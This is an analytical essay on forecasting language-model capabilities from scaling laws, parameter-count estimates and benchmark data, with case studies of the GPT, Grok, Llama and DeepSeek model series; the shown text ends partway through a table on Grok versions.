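Shared wrong answers can also indicate whether a developer trained a new network. Two versions of one network often give the same wrong date for an obscure event, which unrelated models rarely do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the rare-fact questions that both got wrong. For each pair of consecutive versions from GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, the figure was below 10%, about what Li found for models from different companies.

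That result is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's report that OpenAI did not fully retrain its base model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. They could both be right if OpenAI changed the older networks substantially through further training, because Li's test can't distinguish that from training new ones from scratch. Each comparison also used only 11 to 48 questions, and Benjamin and Lawrence did not investigate this part of the paper in detail.

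### What the uncertainty does to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI announced a successor to GPT-5.5 with 10 trillion parameters. A forecaster who believed the April estimate of 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 would calculate a size ratio of 1.03, while one who believed the replication's estimate of 1.5 trillion would calculate 6.7. If data quality stayed the same, the square-root rule would convert these to capability ratios of 1.02 and 2.6. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the capability ratio, the first forecaster would expect almost no gain and the second about 7 points.

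A scaling law's prediction still depends on the starting parameter count. If both models are treated as dense, the re-fitted Chinchilla constants imply that moving to 10 trillion parameters lowers the part of the loss that depends on model size by 1% from the larger starting point and by 48% from the smaller one.

The uncertainty grows when the forecaster has to estimate both sizes. If each estimate has Li's 90% interval, a factor of 3.2 either way, and the errors are independent, a square-root forecast of 2.0 has a range of 0.9 to 4.6. That range doesn't include uncertainty about the data or the rule itself.

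The errors might partly cancel if both models came from the same developer and refused questions equally often, but the Claude Opus results show that a developer's refusal rate can change sharply between versions. Comparisons across developers are no more reliable, because they can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. Li's method estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is four times the size of Claude Opus 4.7 with no penalty, but slightly smaller with a penalty of 2 points.

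Even exact figures can mislead if the forecaster mixes up total and active parameters. Imagine a developer that moves from a dense model with 70 billion parameters to a sparse one shaped like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The three ways of counting give very different forecasts:

| Count used for the sparse model | Size ratio | Square-root rule, same data quality |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (49 billion) | 0.7 | 0.84 |
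| √(total × active) (280 billion) | 4 | 2.0 |
| Total parameters (1.6 trillion) | 23 | 4.8 |

The rule would predict a decline, a doubling or nearly a fivefold gain for the same pair of models, depending on which of the three parameter counts a forecaster uses. Comparing sparse models only with other sparse models can reduce this disagreement. If the ratio of total to active parameters stays the same from one generation to the next, all three counts give the same size ratio.

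### What does size predict?

The estimates for individual closed models are poor, but the underlying relationship between size and recall of obscure facts is strong. In the July revision, which uses 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the share of these facts a model can recall. Benjamin and Lawrence also found that recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size in every reasonable subset of the models they tried.

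Li compared his test with other benchmarks, using developers' published scores for open-weight models. SimpleQA asks short factual questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond asks graduate-level science questions that require more reasoning. For each benchmark, he measured the share of the variation in scores that model size explains and how fast scores rise each month among models of the same size.

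| Benchmark | Number of models | Variation that size accounts for | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

Size predicts a model's factual recall much better than its reasoning ability. On GPQA Diamond, a new model scores about 24 points higher than a model of the same size from a year earlier. On obscure facts, the gain over time is too small to distinguish from zero, and Benjamin and Lawrence got the same result after controlling for developer and model family. Newer small models make better use of the facts they store, without storing noticeably more.

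The 91% figure overstates the case for Li's test. He kept questions partly because larger landmark models could answer them and smaller ones couldn't, which builds in some of the relationship with size. SimpleQA didn't select questions this way, so its 90% is more independent evidence, but it comes from only ten models. The models in the full comparison range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a factor of about 12,000. A relationship that is clear over that range can be of little use for predicting the effect of a single doubling, which should add only about 5 points on Li's test.

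Recall also depends on what a developer put in the training data. Li found that models were more likely to recognise researchers whose names appear often online, for example because they wrote popular software. Two networks of the same size can therefore recall different numbers of facts.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in recall and active parameters for 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence consider this gap partly an artefact of Li's sample, in which active counts vary little and lie mostly between 10 and 40 billion. In the April data, the typical error in predicted size was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. Benjamin and Lawrence still agree that total parameters predict recall better, and that a sparse model with 600 billion total and 37 billion active parameters recalls about as much as a dense model with 600 billion.

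The square root of total × active parameters therefore doesn't work for recall. It equates that 600-billion-parameter model with a dense one of 149 billion. Li's separate fits for dense and sparse models imply that the rule also fails at larger sizes. The rule equates DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a dense model of 280 billion parameters, which should recall only about 61% of his facts, while a typical sparse model with 1.6 trillion total parameters should recall about 75%.

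A plausible explanation is that a model can store facts in all its experts, even though each token uses only a few of them. Adding experts then increases what the model can remember without increasing the computation per token. The right parameter count is therefore the active count for predicting training compute, the total count for predicting factual recall, and something in between for predicting loss.

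## How well can benchmark scores be predicted from scale?

A developer can often predict its next model's benchmark scores from smaller models trained on the same data with the same methods, as long as the new model uses no more than about a hundred times as much compute as the smaller ones. Outsiders predict less accurately because the same increase in scale produces different gains across developers and tests. Scaling laws also predict only a model's loss, so forecasters need a second step to estimate its score from that loss.

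### From loss to score

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes Meta's two-step forecast for Llama 3. Meta first fitted a curve relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's multiple-choice questions. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to the percentage of questions answered correctly. The first curve gives a larger model's expected loss, and the second converts that loss into a forecast score.

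The second curve is S-shaped because a score can't fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. It has the same form as the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with loss in place of capability. Suppose a test offers four options per question, so that guessing scores 25%, and the curve is:

score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 1)))

The constants are invented for illustration. The table shows what happens when the loss falls by 0.1 at three places on the curve.

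| Position | Loss | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1.40 to 1.30 | 26.3% to 28.6% | 2.2 points |
| Middle | 1.05 to 0.95 | 53.3% to 71.7% | 18.4 points |
| Top | 0.60 to 0.50 | 98.7% to 99.5% | 0.8 points |

To predict the gain in score, a forecaster needs to know both how much a larger network would lower the loss and where the model sits on the curve relating loss to score. The model's position also affects the forecast's accuracy, since an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the forecast score by 3.7 points at the steepest part of the curve but by only 0.3 points at a loss of 1.4.

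To locate the curve, the forecaster needs some models whose scores have already started to rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tried the two-step method when the small models all scored close to zero. The fitted curve was essentially flat, and the forecasts missed by 16 to 24 percentage points. Adding models that already score above zero would help locate the curve, but the target model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, was near the steepest part, where small errors in predicted loss still cause large errors in predicted score.

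Some forecasters predict benchmark scores from the average loss on general text instead of the loss on a benchmark's own answers. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this approach assumes that the average loss is enough to predict every score and that a logistic curve (the S-shape above) describes the relationship. The first assumption is doubtful when two models have learned from different text, because one could be better at predicting text in general and still know less about the subject of a particular test.

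In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) got good results predicting benchmark scores from the loss on the benchmark itself. They trained 255 models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP each and related compute to loss using the best model at each budget. They then added an 8-billion-parameter model of their own and fitted an S-curve relating loss to MMLU score. Models from three outside families, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, followed the same curve. This supports the second step of the forecast, from loss to score, but they measured the outside models' losses rather than predicting them.

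### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", which they defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). They listed 137 of them, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences. Typically, models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improve quickly. If these jumps are real and nothing precedes them, forecasters can't predict them by studying small models.

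*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) argued that the scoring method produces many of the jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). At a probability of 0.7 per token, it succeeds 2.8% of the time, and at 0.9 it succeeds 35% of the time. The probability per token rises by 0.2 in each step, but the score rises by about 3 percentage points in the first and 32 in the second. A scorer that gave credit for each correct token would show steady improvement.

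The format of the question can also hide a trend. Researchers had cited MMLU as a test with unpredictable jumps, so Held and colleagues compared three ways of asking its questions:

- When the model chose a letter from A to D, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss, and the best model scored 82.0%.
- When they measured the probability of the answer's full text without listing the options, scale explained 68%, but the best score fell to 57.7%.
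- When they listed the options and measured the probability of the letter and full text together, scale explained 61%, and the best score was 81.3%.

The third format made the results much more predictable at almost no cost in accuracy.

Testing too few models can also make a smooth but steep curve look like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) gives the example of testing only five models spread over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of scale. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used dozens of models and found smooth S-curves on tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent.

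Some researchers dispute that the jumps are artefacts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* also cites a 2024 study by Du and colleagues, who found real breaks in performance at particular levels of loss. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports a third explanation, in which larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt, and post-training makes them better at following instructions. On this view, a new ability combines gradual improvements that forecasters could track separately.

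Better scoring doesn't remove all the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On other tasks, as models grow, scores can fall, stay flat and then rise, or fall and then recover.

The argument that all-or-nothing scoring causes the reported jumps is persuasive for many of them, but sometimes such a score is the one that matters. For example, an account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless. A forecaster can still predict an all-or-nothing score by tracking a smoother measure and converting it, but only after finding a measure that works for that task.

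### Does a lower loss make a model more useful?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue on their site AI Snake Oil that people misread scaling laws. The laws show that larger models get better at predicting the next word, as measured by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. But users care about what a model can do and hardly at all about perplexity, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no regularity that guarantees new abilities at the next scale. They accept that an ability would be predictable given a measure that improves smoothly with scale, but they think such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

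The best reply is that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or tokeniser. Lourie and colleagues rely on this 2025 result and checked it with two versions of the transformer that place the normalisation layers differently. On several simple benchmarks, including an easy set of school science questions, both versions followed the same trend relating loss to accuracy. If the result holds generally, a developer who lowers the loss without changing the data also gains the abilities that come with the lower loss.

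The reply shows that loss matters to users indirectly, but not which abilities will appear, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. The reply's condition also rarely holds between flagship models, because developers usually change the training data, which Lourie and colleagues say breaks the correspondence. Held and colleagues' results on MMLU suggest a partial remedy, since the loss on a benchmark's own answers predicted accuracy even for models trained on different data.

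Part of the objection still applies even where the forecasts work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish benchmark performance from usefulness in practice, and the two-step method predicts only benchmark performance. Predicting how useful a model will be at work would require a third step that uses benchmark scores to predict results in real jobs.

### How far ahead can small models predict?

Predictions from a scaling law fitted to small training runs become less certain the further they extend beyond those runs. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the increase in compute. For example, an error of 0.01 changes the predicted reducible loss by about 2% after a tenfold increase in compute, and by about 10% after a ten-thousandfold increase. Uncertainty about the irreducible loss, which no model can remove, makes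 the predictions less certain still.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far forecasts reach on tasks where a model writes out its own solution. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and included snapshots from different points in training. The tests were 128 school-level word problems from a benchmark called GSM8K and 128 competition problems from another called MATH. A model had k attempts at each problem and passed if at least one was correct. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this law, in which C is training compute and the other letters on the right are constants that depend on k:

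−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

They then tried to predict the results of the model that used the most training compute, which had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. They fitted the law only to models below a compute limit and repeated the test with different limits. On GSM8K, with 1 or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

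For 1 or 100 attempts, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate levelled off at about 10%. If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. Such forecasts can distinguish a weak model from a strong one but are a poor guide to small gains.

Schaeffer and colleagues also replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula. This law matched the models used to fit it more closely, and it became reliable within a factor of about 100 to 300 of the target model's compute. But it didn't significantly improve the forecast for the largest model over using compute alone. It had a slight advantage with few attempts, but this disappeared with many.

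The third predictor was the probability a model gave to reference solutions written in advance. The constants fitted with this predictor stayed stable even when the largest model in the fit had about 100,000 times less compute than the target model, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall than those of the other predictors. A forecaster would still have to predict that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet.

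Lourie and colleagues found a similar range for loss. Scaling laws they fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters predicted loss well for models with up to 268 million, about eight times the size. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, eight times the size takes 64 times the compute, which is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' factor of 100. Beyond 268 million parameters, laws fitted to different random samples of runs diverged because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

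That uncertainty can reverse a comparison between designs. When Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate irreducible loss for each of the two transformer versions, the version that had done worse in their experiments appeared to overtake the other at larger scales. When they fitted one value for both, it never did. The two fits predicted the held-out models about equally well.

Predicting accuracy directly, without first predicting loss, can shorten the range over which forecasts are reliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted an S-curve to a model's accuracy over its first 80,000 training steps. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the curve matched those steps well but was about 11 percentage points too high at step 1.4 million, less than 20 times as far into training. On Winogrande, the same method was only about 2 points too low.

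The step from one generation to the next can fall well within these limits, since doubling both parameters and tokens takes only four times the compute. However, the tests used models from one family, trained on the same data with the same methods. A developer can train such a family before a large run, but an outsider usually can't.

### What do the small runs have to cover?

Even a developer with its own small models can get a misleading scaling law from them. Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each model size. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256.

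Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes too little will make the small models look worse than they should, which can distort the slope of the scaling law.

The choice of sizes and token counts causes a different problem, and it matters for anyone who wants to know the effect of parameters alone. Developers often train every small model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so that D = kN. If the exponents for size and data are equal, the reducible loss becomes:

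A/N^α + B/(kN)^α = (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets. With 20 tokens per parameter and an exponent of 0.35, A = 400 and B = 2,000 give the same predictions as A = 800 and B = 859, so no run at that ratio could show which pair is right. Under the second pair, limited size accounts for twice as much loss, so the predicted benefit of adding parameters without adding data is twice as large. This is a practical problem because the measured exponents are nearly equal.

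Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, with about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, which varied the ratio much more widely. The researchers fitted four kinds of scaling law to each set, using five text collections, then used the fitted laws to predict the loss of models that were in neither set.

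The more varied runs gave the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons and reduced the typical error from 0.237 to 0.156. The choice of runs also changed the estimate of how the best model size grows with compute, C. On Wikipedia text, the estimate was C^0.36 from the runs with fixed ratios and C^0.68 from the varied runs.

The comparisons behind the 97.3% reused the same trained models, so they provide less independent evidence than the figure suggests. Kricheli and colleagues also checked public results from ten collections of training runs, some of which included much larger models. Varied runs won about half the comparisons in those collections, so the advantage may not carry over to the sizes that developers care about. But the algebra applies at any size, and a forecaster should distrust any claim about the separate effect of parameters that is based on runs at a single ratio.

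A single scaling law can also hide differences between subjects. Held and colleagues found that models trained on a collection of openly licensed text had 29% worse loss on MMLU's humanities questions than on its science and mathematics questions at 10¹⁸ FLOP of compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap was within 5%.

However, models fell further behind on Nigerian English relative to American English, by 0.3% to 0.8% with each tenfold increase in compute, while they caught up slightly on Canadian English. Increasing scale therefore helps some users more than others, and an average score doesn't show the difference.

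### Which predictors work across developers?

Outsiders have to combine results from models by many developers, who use different data and methods. Outsiders have several possible predictors, but some are available only after a model's release.

| Predictor | What the forecaster needs | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Active parameters and tokens, or the number of chips and how long they ran | Sometimes, as an estimate |
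| Release date | The developer's schedule | Approximately |
| Other benchmarks | The new model's scores on several tests | Not to outsiders |
| User ratings | Many votes comparing the model with others | Usually not |

Benchmark scores are hard to predict from compute across developers because some developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues collected results for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They combined the scores into a few weighted averages, called principal components, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component explained nearly 80% of that variation and served as a measure of general capability.

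Within each family examined, this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes differed greatly. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 to the measure in the Llama 2 family and 0.13 in OPT, an earlier family also from Meta. A forecaster who applied OPT's slope to Llama 2 would have predicted a quarter of the actual gain.

Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted difficult tasks from a model's results on simpler benchmarks. They fitted the relationship to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. The table shows the square root of their average squared error, in percentage points, on four supposedly emergent tasks.

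| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The other benchmarks predicted all four tasks better. Using the results of weaker models, they also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a program that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the curves extended well to 20 models they collected later, including one with 405 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing models.

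But this method predicts the next model's performance from its scores on simpler benchmarks, not from its scale. Someone has to measure those scores first or predict them in some other way. The method also depends on those scores reflecting the model's real ability, so it can fail when test questions have leaked into the training data.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast the best models available at a given time. They started from either training compute or release date. They then predicted benchmark scores directly or through an intermediate measure of capability, which was either Ruan and colleagues' first component or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They fitted each method to earlier models from a set of 38 and tested it on later ones. These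 were the typical errors, in percentage points, for models at the frontier:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |

When forecasts used an intermediate measure, release date predicted scores better than compute did. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects both better methods and growth in compute, whereas compute leaves out the better methods. They had already adjusted compute for unbalanced training, so the result doesn't come from comparing oversized models with well-proportioned ones.

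Release date is a useful predictor only for the best models of their time. A developer may release a small model on the same day as its flagship, and a forecast based on date would give both the same score. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, including weaker ones, the typical error was 14.6 points using release date and 10.2 using compute. Their frontier comparison included few models, and some of the test periods covered only about two months.

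A forecast based on release date also assumes that past trends continue. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their predictions to models that had improved mainly through pretraining, and warned that models trained to reason for longer might progress faster. Their forecast interval for the best agents reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, it ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

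Scores for agents also depend on the software around the model. With the same parameter count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified using Pimpale and colleagues' simple tools and 62.2% using the best publicly known set-up. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best ones, so a forecaster has to specify the set-up as well as the model.

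### Can a compute budget predict the best achievable score?

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve showing the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below at a given amount of pretraining compute. They call this the capability boundary. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% for following instructions, 54% for the hardest problems in MATH and 42% for GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

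Scores rose more regularly with compute for the best models than for average ones. Base models with more compute often scored lower than ones with less, but the boundary for post-trained models, meaning the best score reached at each level of compute, rose much more consistently. Base models were already close to this boundary on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions.

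To test whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to each of the first three, and checked it against the next. If the boundary still holds, 98% of the newer models should fall below it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of 98% on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH (difficult tasks from BIG-bench) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). On the hardest MATH problems, and to a lesser extent on following instructions, more new models than expected beat the earliest boundary.

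The coverage error of 2% measures how many models beat the boundary, not by how much, so it doesn't mean that the curve predicts scores to within 2 points. If 4% of new models beat the boundary instead of the expected 2%, the error would be 2 points. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute, so compute helped by less than the headline result suggests.

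Zhang and colleagues also compared models only where the compute ranges of the two periods overlapped. Their test therefore shows how well an old boundary describes new models within the old compute range. Forecasters of the next frontier model usually need to predict the performance of a model with far more compute than any before it, and the test doesn't show whether the boundary can be used for that.

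The old boundaries still held for most tasks among models released up to March 2026. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the improvement came mostly from models with large amounts of compute. A forecaster who relied on the old mathematics boundary would have underestimated the best new models in this high-compute range, which matters most for predicting the next frontier model.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate model with parameter count and release date as the predictors. It estimates the 98% boundary for models with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of the data:

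| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Parameter count was the same at both dates, so a forecast based on it alone would have predicted no change on either test. A scaling law fitted to one old model family would also have missed the gain. Schaeffer and colleagues' curve for Pythia implies that, even with unlimited compute, a model built the same way would solve only about 14% of GSM8K's much easier problems on the first attempt.

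More parameters still help in the fitted model, but how much depends on the test. If Zhang and colleagues used natural logarithms, doubling the parameter count of one of the latest 13-billion-parameter models would raise the boundary by about 8 points on MMLU-Pro and 2 points on MATH. The gain on MATH is smaller, despite its larger size coefficient, because these models are already near the top of its S-curve. These estimates are rough, since the same fit gives no effect of size on MMLU-Pro for the earliest models.

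## What happened when models grew, shrank or stayed the same size?

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models improved as they grew. Since 2023, frontier models have kept improving whether developers made them larger, made them smaller or kept them the same size, so the change in size from one model to the next has been a poor guide to the gain. Size still makes a clear difference among models that one developer trains by similar methods and releases together.

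### Nine steps between models

The table applies the square-root rule to nine pairs of models. All scores come from one edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI published in 2026 with an analysis of GPT-4's long lead. A "disclosed" size comes from the developer's documentation, a "claimed" one from an executive's remark that outsiders can't check, and an "estimated" one from an outsider. For sparse models, size means total parameters. The points in brackets are the rule's ratio converted at Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 points per doubling.

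| Step | Size | Size ratio | Rule's forecast with a data-quality multiplier of 1 | Multiplier needed to avoid predicting a decline | Measured change in ECI | Multiplier needed to match that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 1.8 trillion to 200 billion (estimated) | 0.11 | 0.33 (−7.9 points) | 9 | +3.0 | 20 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 3 trillion, both (claimed) | 1 | 1.00 (0) | 1 | +8.0 | 9 |
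| Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 | 3 trillion to 0.5 trillion (claimed) | 0.17 | 0.41 (−6.5) | 6 | +7.2 | 44 |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | 70 billion, both (disclosed) | 1 | 1.00 (0) | 1 | +9.3 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B to Llama 4 Maverick | 405 to 400 billion (disclosed) | 0.99 | 0.99 (0) | 1.01 | +4.1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | 671 billion, both (disclosed) | 1 | 1.00 (0) | 1 | +13.6 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro | 671 billion to 1.6 trillion (disclosed) | 2.4 | 1.54 (+3.1) | 0.42 | +3.1 | 1 |
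| Kimi K2 to K2.5 | 1 trillion, both (disclosed) | 1 | 1.00 (0) | 1 | +8.0 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B to Qwen 3.5 Plus | 235 to 397 billion (disclosed) | 1.7 | 1.30 (+1.9) | 0.59 | +2.0 | 1 |

The last column shows the multiplier the rule would need to match the observed gain. A gain of g points is a capability ratio of 2^(g/5). Because the rule takes a square root, the required multiplier is 2^(2g/5) ÷ size ratio. The values range from 1 to 44. Like the multiplier calculated earlier for Llama 3, each is what remains after accounting for size, so it includes every other change the developer made.

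The two steps in which the model grew brought two of the three smallest gains, but that doesn't mean growth is harmful. The sample is only nine steps and is limited to models whose sizes someone has disclosed, claimed or estimated. The time between releases also ranges from about five to fourteen months.

Scores from different editions of the index shouldn't go in the same table. Llama 3 70B leads Llama 2 70B by 9 points here, but Epoch AI's separate page on Llama 3 70B implied a lead of about 15. Either Epoch AI has revised the scores since, or the older model on that page was a smaller version of Llama 2.

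### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, which OpenAI has never confirmed. With a data-quality multiplier of 1, the square-root rule gives a capability ratio of 39 from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and 3.2 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Using Thompson's estimate of 1 trillion for GPT-4, the second ratio falls to 2.4.

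These forecasts got the direction right, but the amounts can't be checked for the early models because GPT-1 to GPT-3 came out before most of the index's benchmarks existed. The effect of size also can't be isolated by comparing successive models. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 66 times GPT-3's, while its parameter count was about ten times as large. If GPT-4 were a dense model, the remaining factor of 6.4 would have to come from extra training tokens. If it is sparse, as press reports have suggested, fewer parameters were active for each token, so data accounts for even more of the increase.

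GPT-4 then led the index for roughly a year. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. A forecaster in 2023 therefore had good reason to associate a large increase in size with a large and lasting advantage, and might have expected the next advance to come from an even larger model. Erdil calculates that models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 if the earlier growth had continued.

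### Why frontier models shrank in 2023 and 2024

Frontier models got smaller instead. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

Erdil based the estimate for GPT-4o on speed and price. In late 2024, OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. He then used an Epoch AI model of how fast and how cheaply a network can run on Nvidia's H200 chips, assuming each chip costs $3 an hour. A network had to be much smaller than GPT-4 to run comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second, and an eighth of the size fitted best. He warns that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

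The forecast would still be wrong if GPT-4o had twice as many parameters as estimated. At 400 billion parameters, the rule would give a capability ratio of 0.47, and a forecaster would need a data-quality multiplier of 4.5 just to predict no change.

The measured gain of 3 points is weak evidence of improvement. Epoch AI scores two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, at 125.8 and 121.7, and that gap is larger than the one between the first version and GPT-4o. But the data rule out the predicted fall of 7.9 points. Even if GPT-4's true score were at the top of its 90% interval and GPT-4o's were at the bottom of its interval, the drop would be 7.4 points.

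Open-weight models, whose sizes anyone can check, show the same pattern. Llama 3.3 70B scores 127.5. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scores 127.5 in its first version and 128.7 in its second. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8, and Claude 3 Opus, the largest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, scores 126.9. If Erdil's figure for GPT-4 is right, Llama 3.3 matched it with about one twenty-sixth of the parameters.

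Erdil gives several reasons for the change, and the most important is the cost of serving users. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. A developer that serves more than three tokens for every token in the training data therefore uses more computation running the model than training it. Demand rose sharply after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and a smaller model cuts the cost of every answer. Developers made up for some of the lost size by training on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio.

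Developers also used distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one, for example by writing its training text. Erdil thinks that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. If so, the size of those unreleased models contributed to their scores, and a comparison of released models misses that contribution.

The move from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's also favoured smaller networks with more data, but it could happen only once. Erdil's other two reasons concern new uses of compute. A model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees has to generate each one quickly and cheaply. A developer can also increase the total compute behind a model, without enlarging the network, by buying expensive synthetic training text.

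He didn't expect the shrinking to last. He argued that a bigger network should get more out of the same large reasoning budget, because a small one can lose coherence over a long text or miss complex patterns. In December 2024 he gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow by less than a factor of 10 over three years.

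Two models from early 2025 fit the first forecast. Musk claimed that Grok 3 has 3 trillion parameters, and Epoch AI describes GPT-4.5 as the largest model in OpenAI's GPT series. Nobody can properly check the forecast because most developers have not said how large their models are.

### The Grok series

Grok is the best available test of the square-root rule because Musk has given a size for almost every version, and the sizes went down as well as up. A forecaster would also rely on Musk for the size of Grok 5, so a supporter of the rule can't easily accept that figure and dismiss his earlier ones.

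| Model | Status at the end of November 2026 | Claimed size | Ratio to the previous model | Rule's forecast with a data-quality multiplier of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Released July 2025 | 3 trillion | 1 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.20 | Released February 2026 | 0.5 trillion | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.5 | Released | 1.5 trillion | 3 | 1.73 |
| Grok 4.6 | Released August 2026 | 1.5 trillion | 1 | 1.00 |
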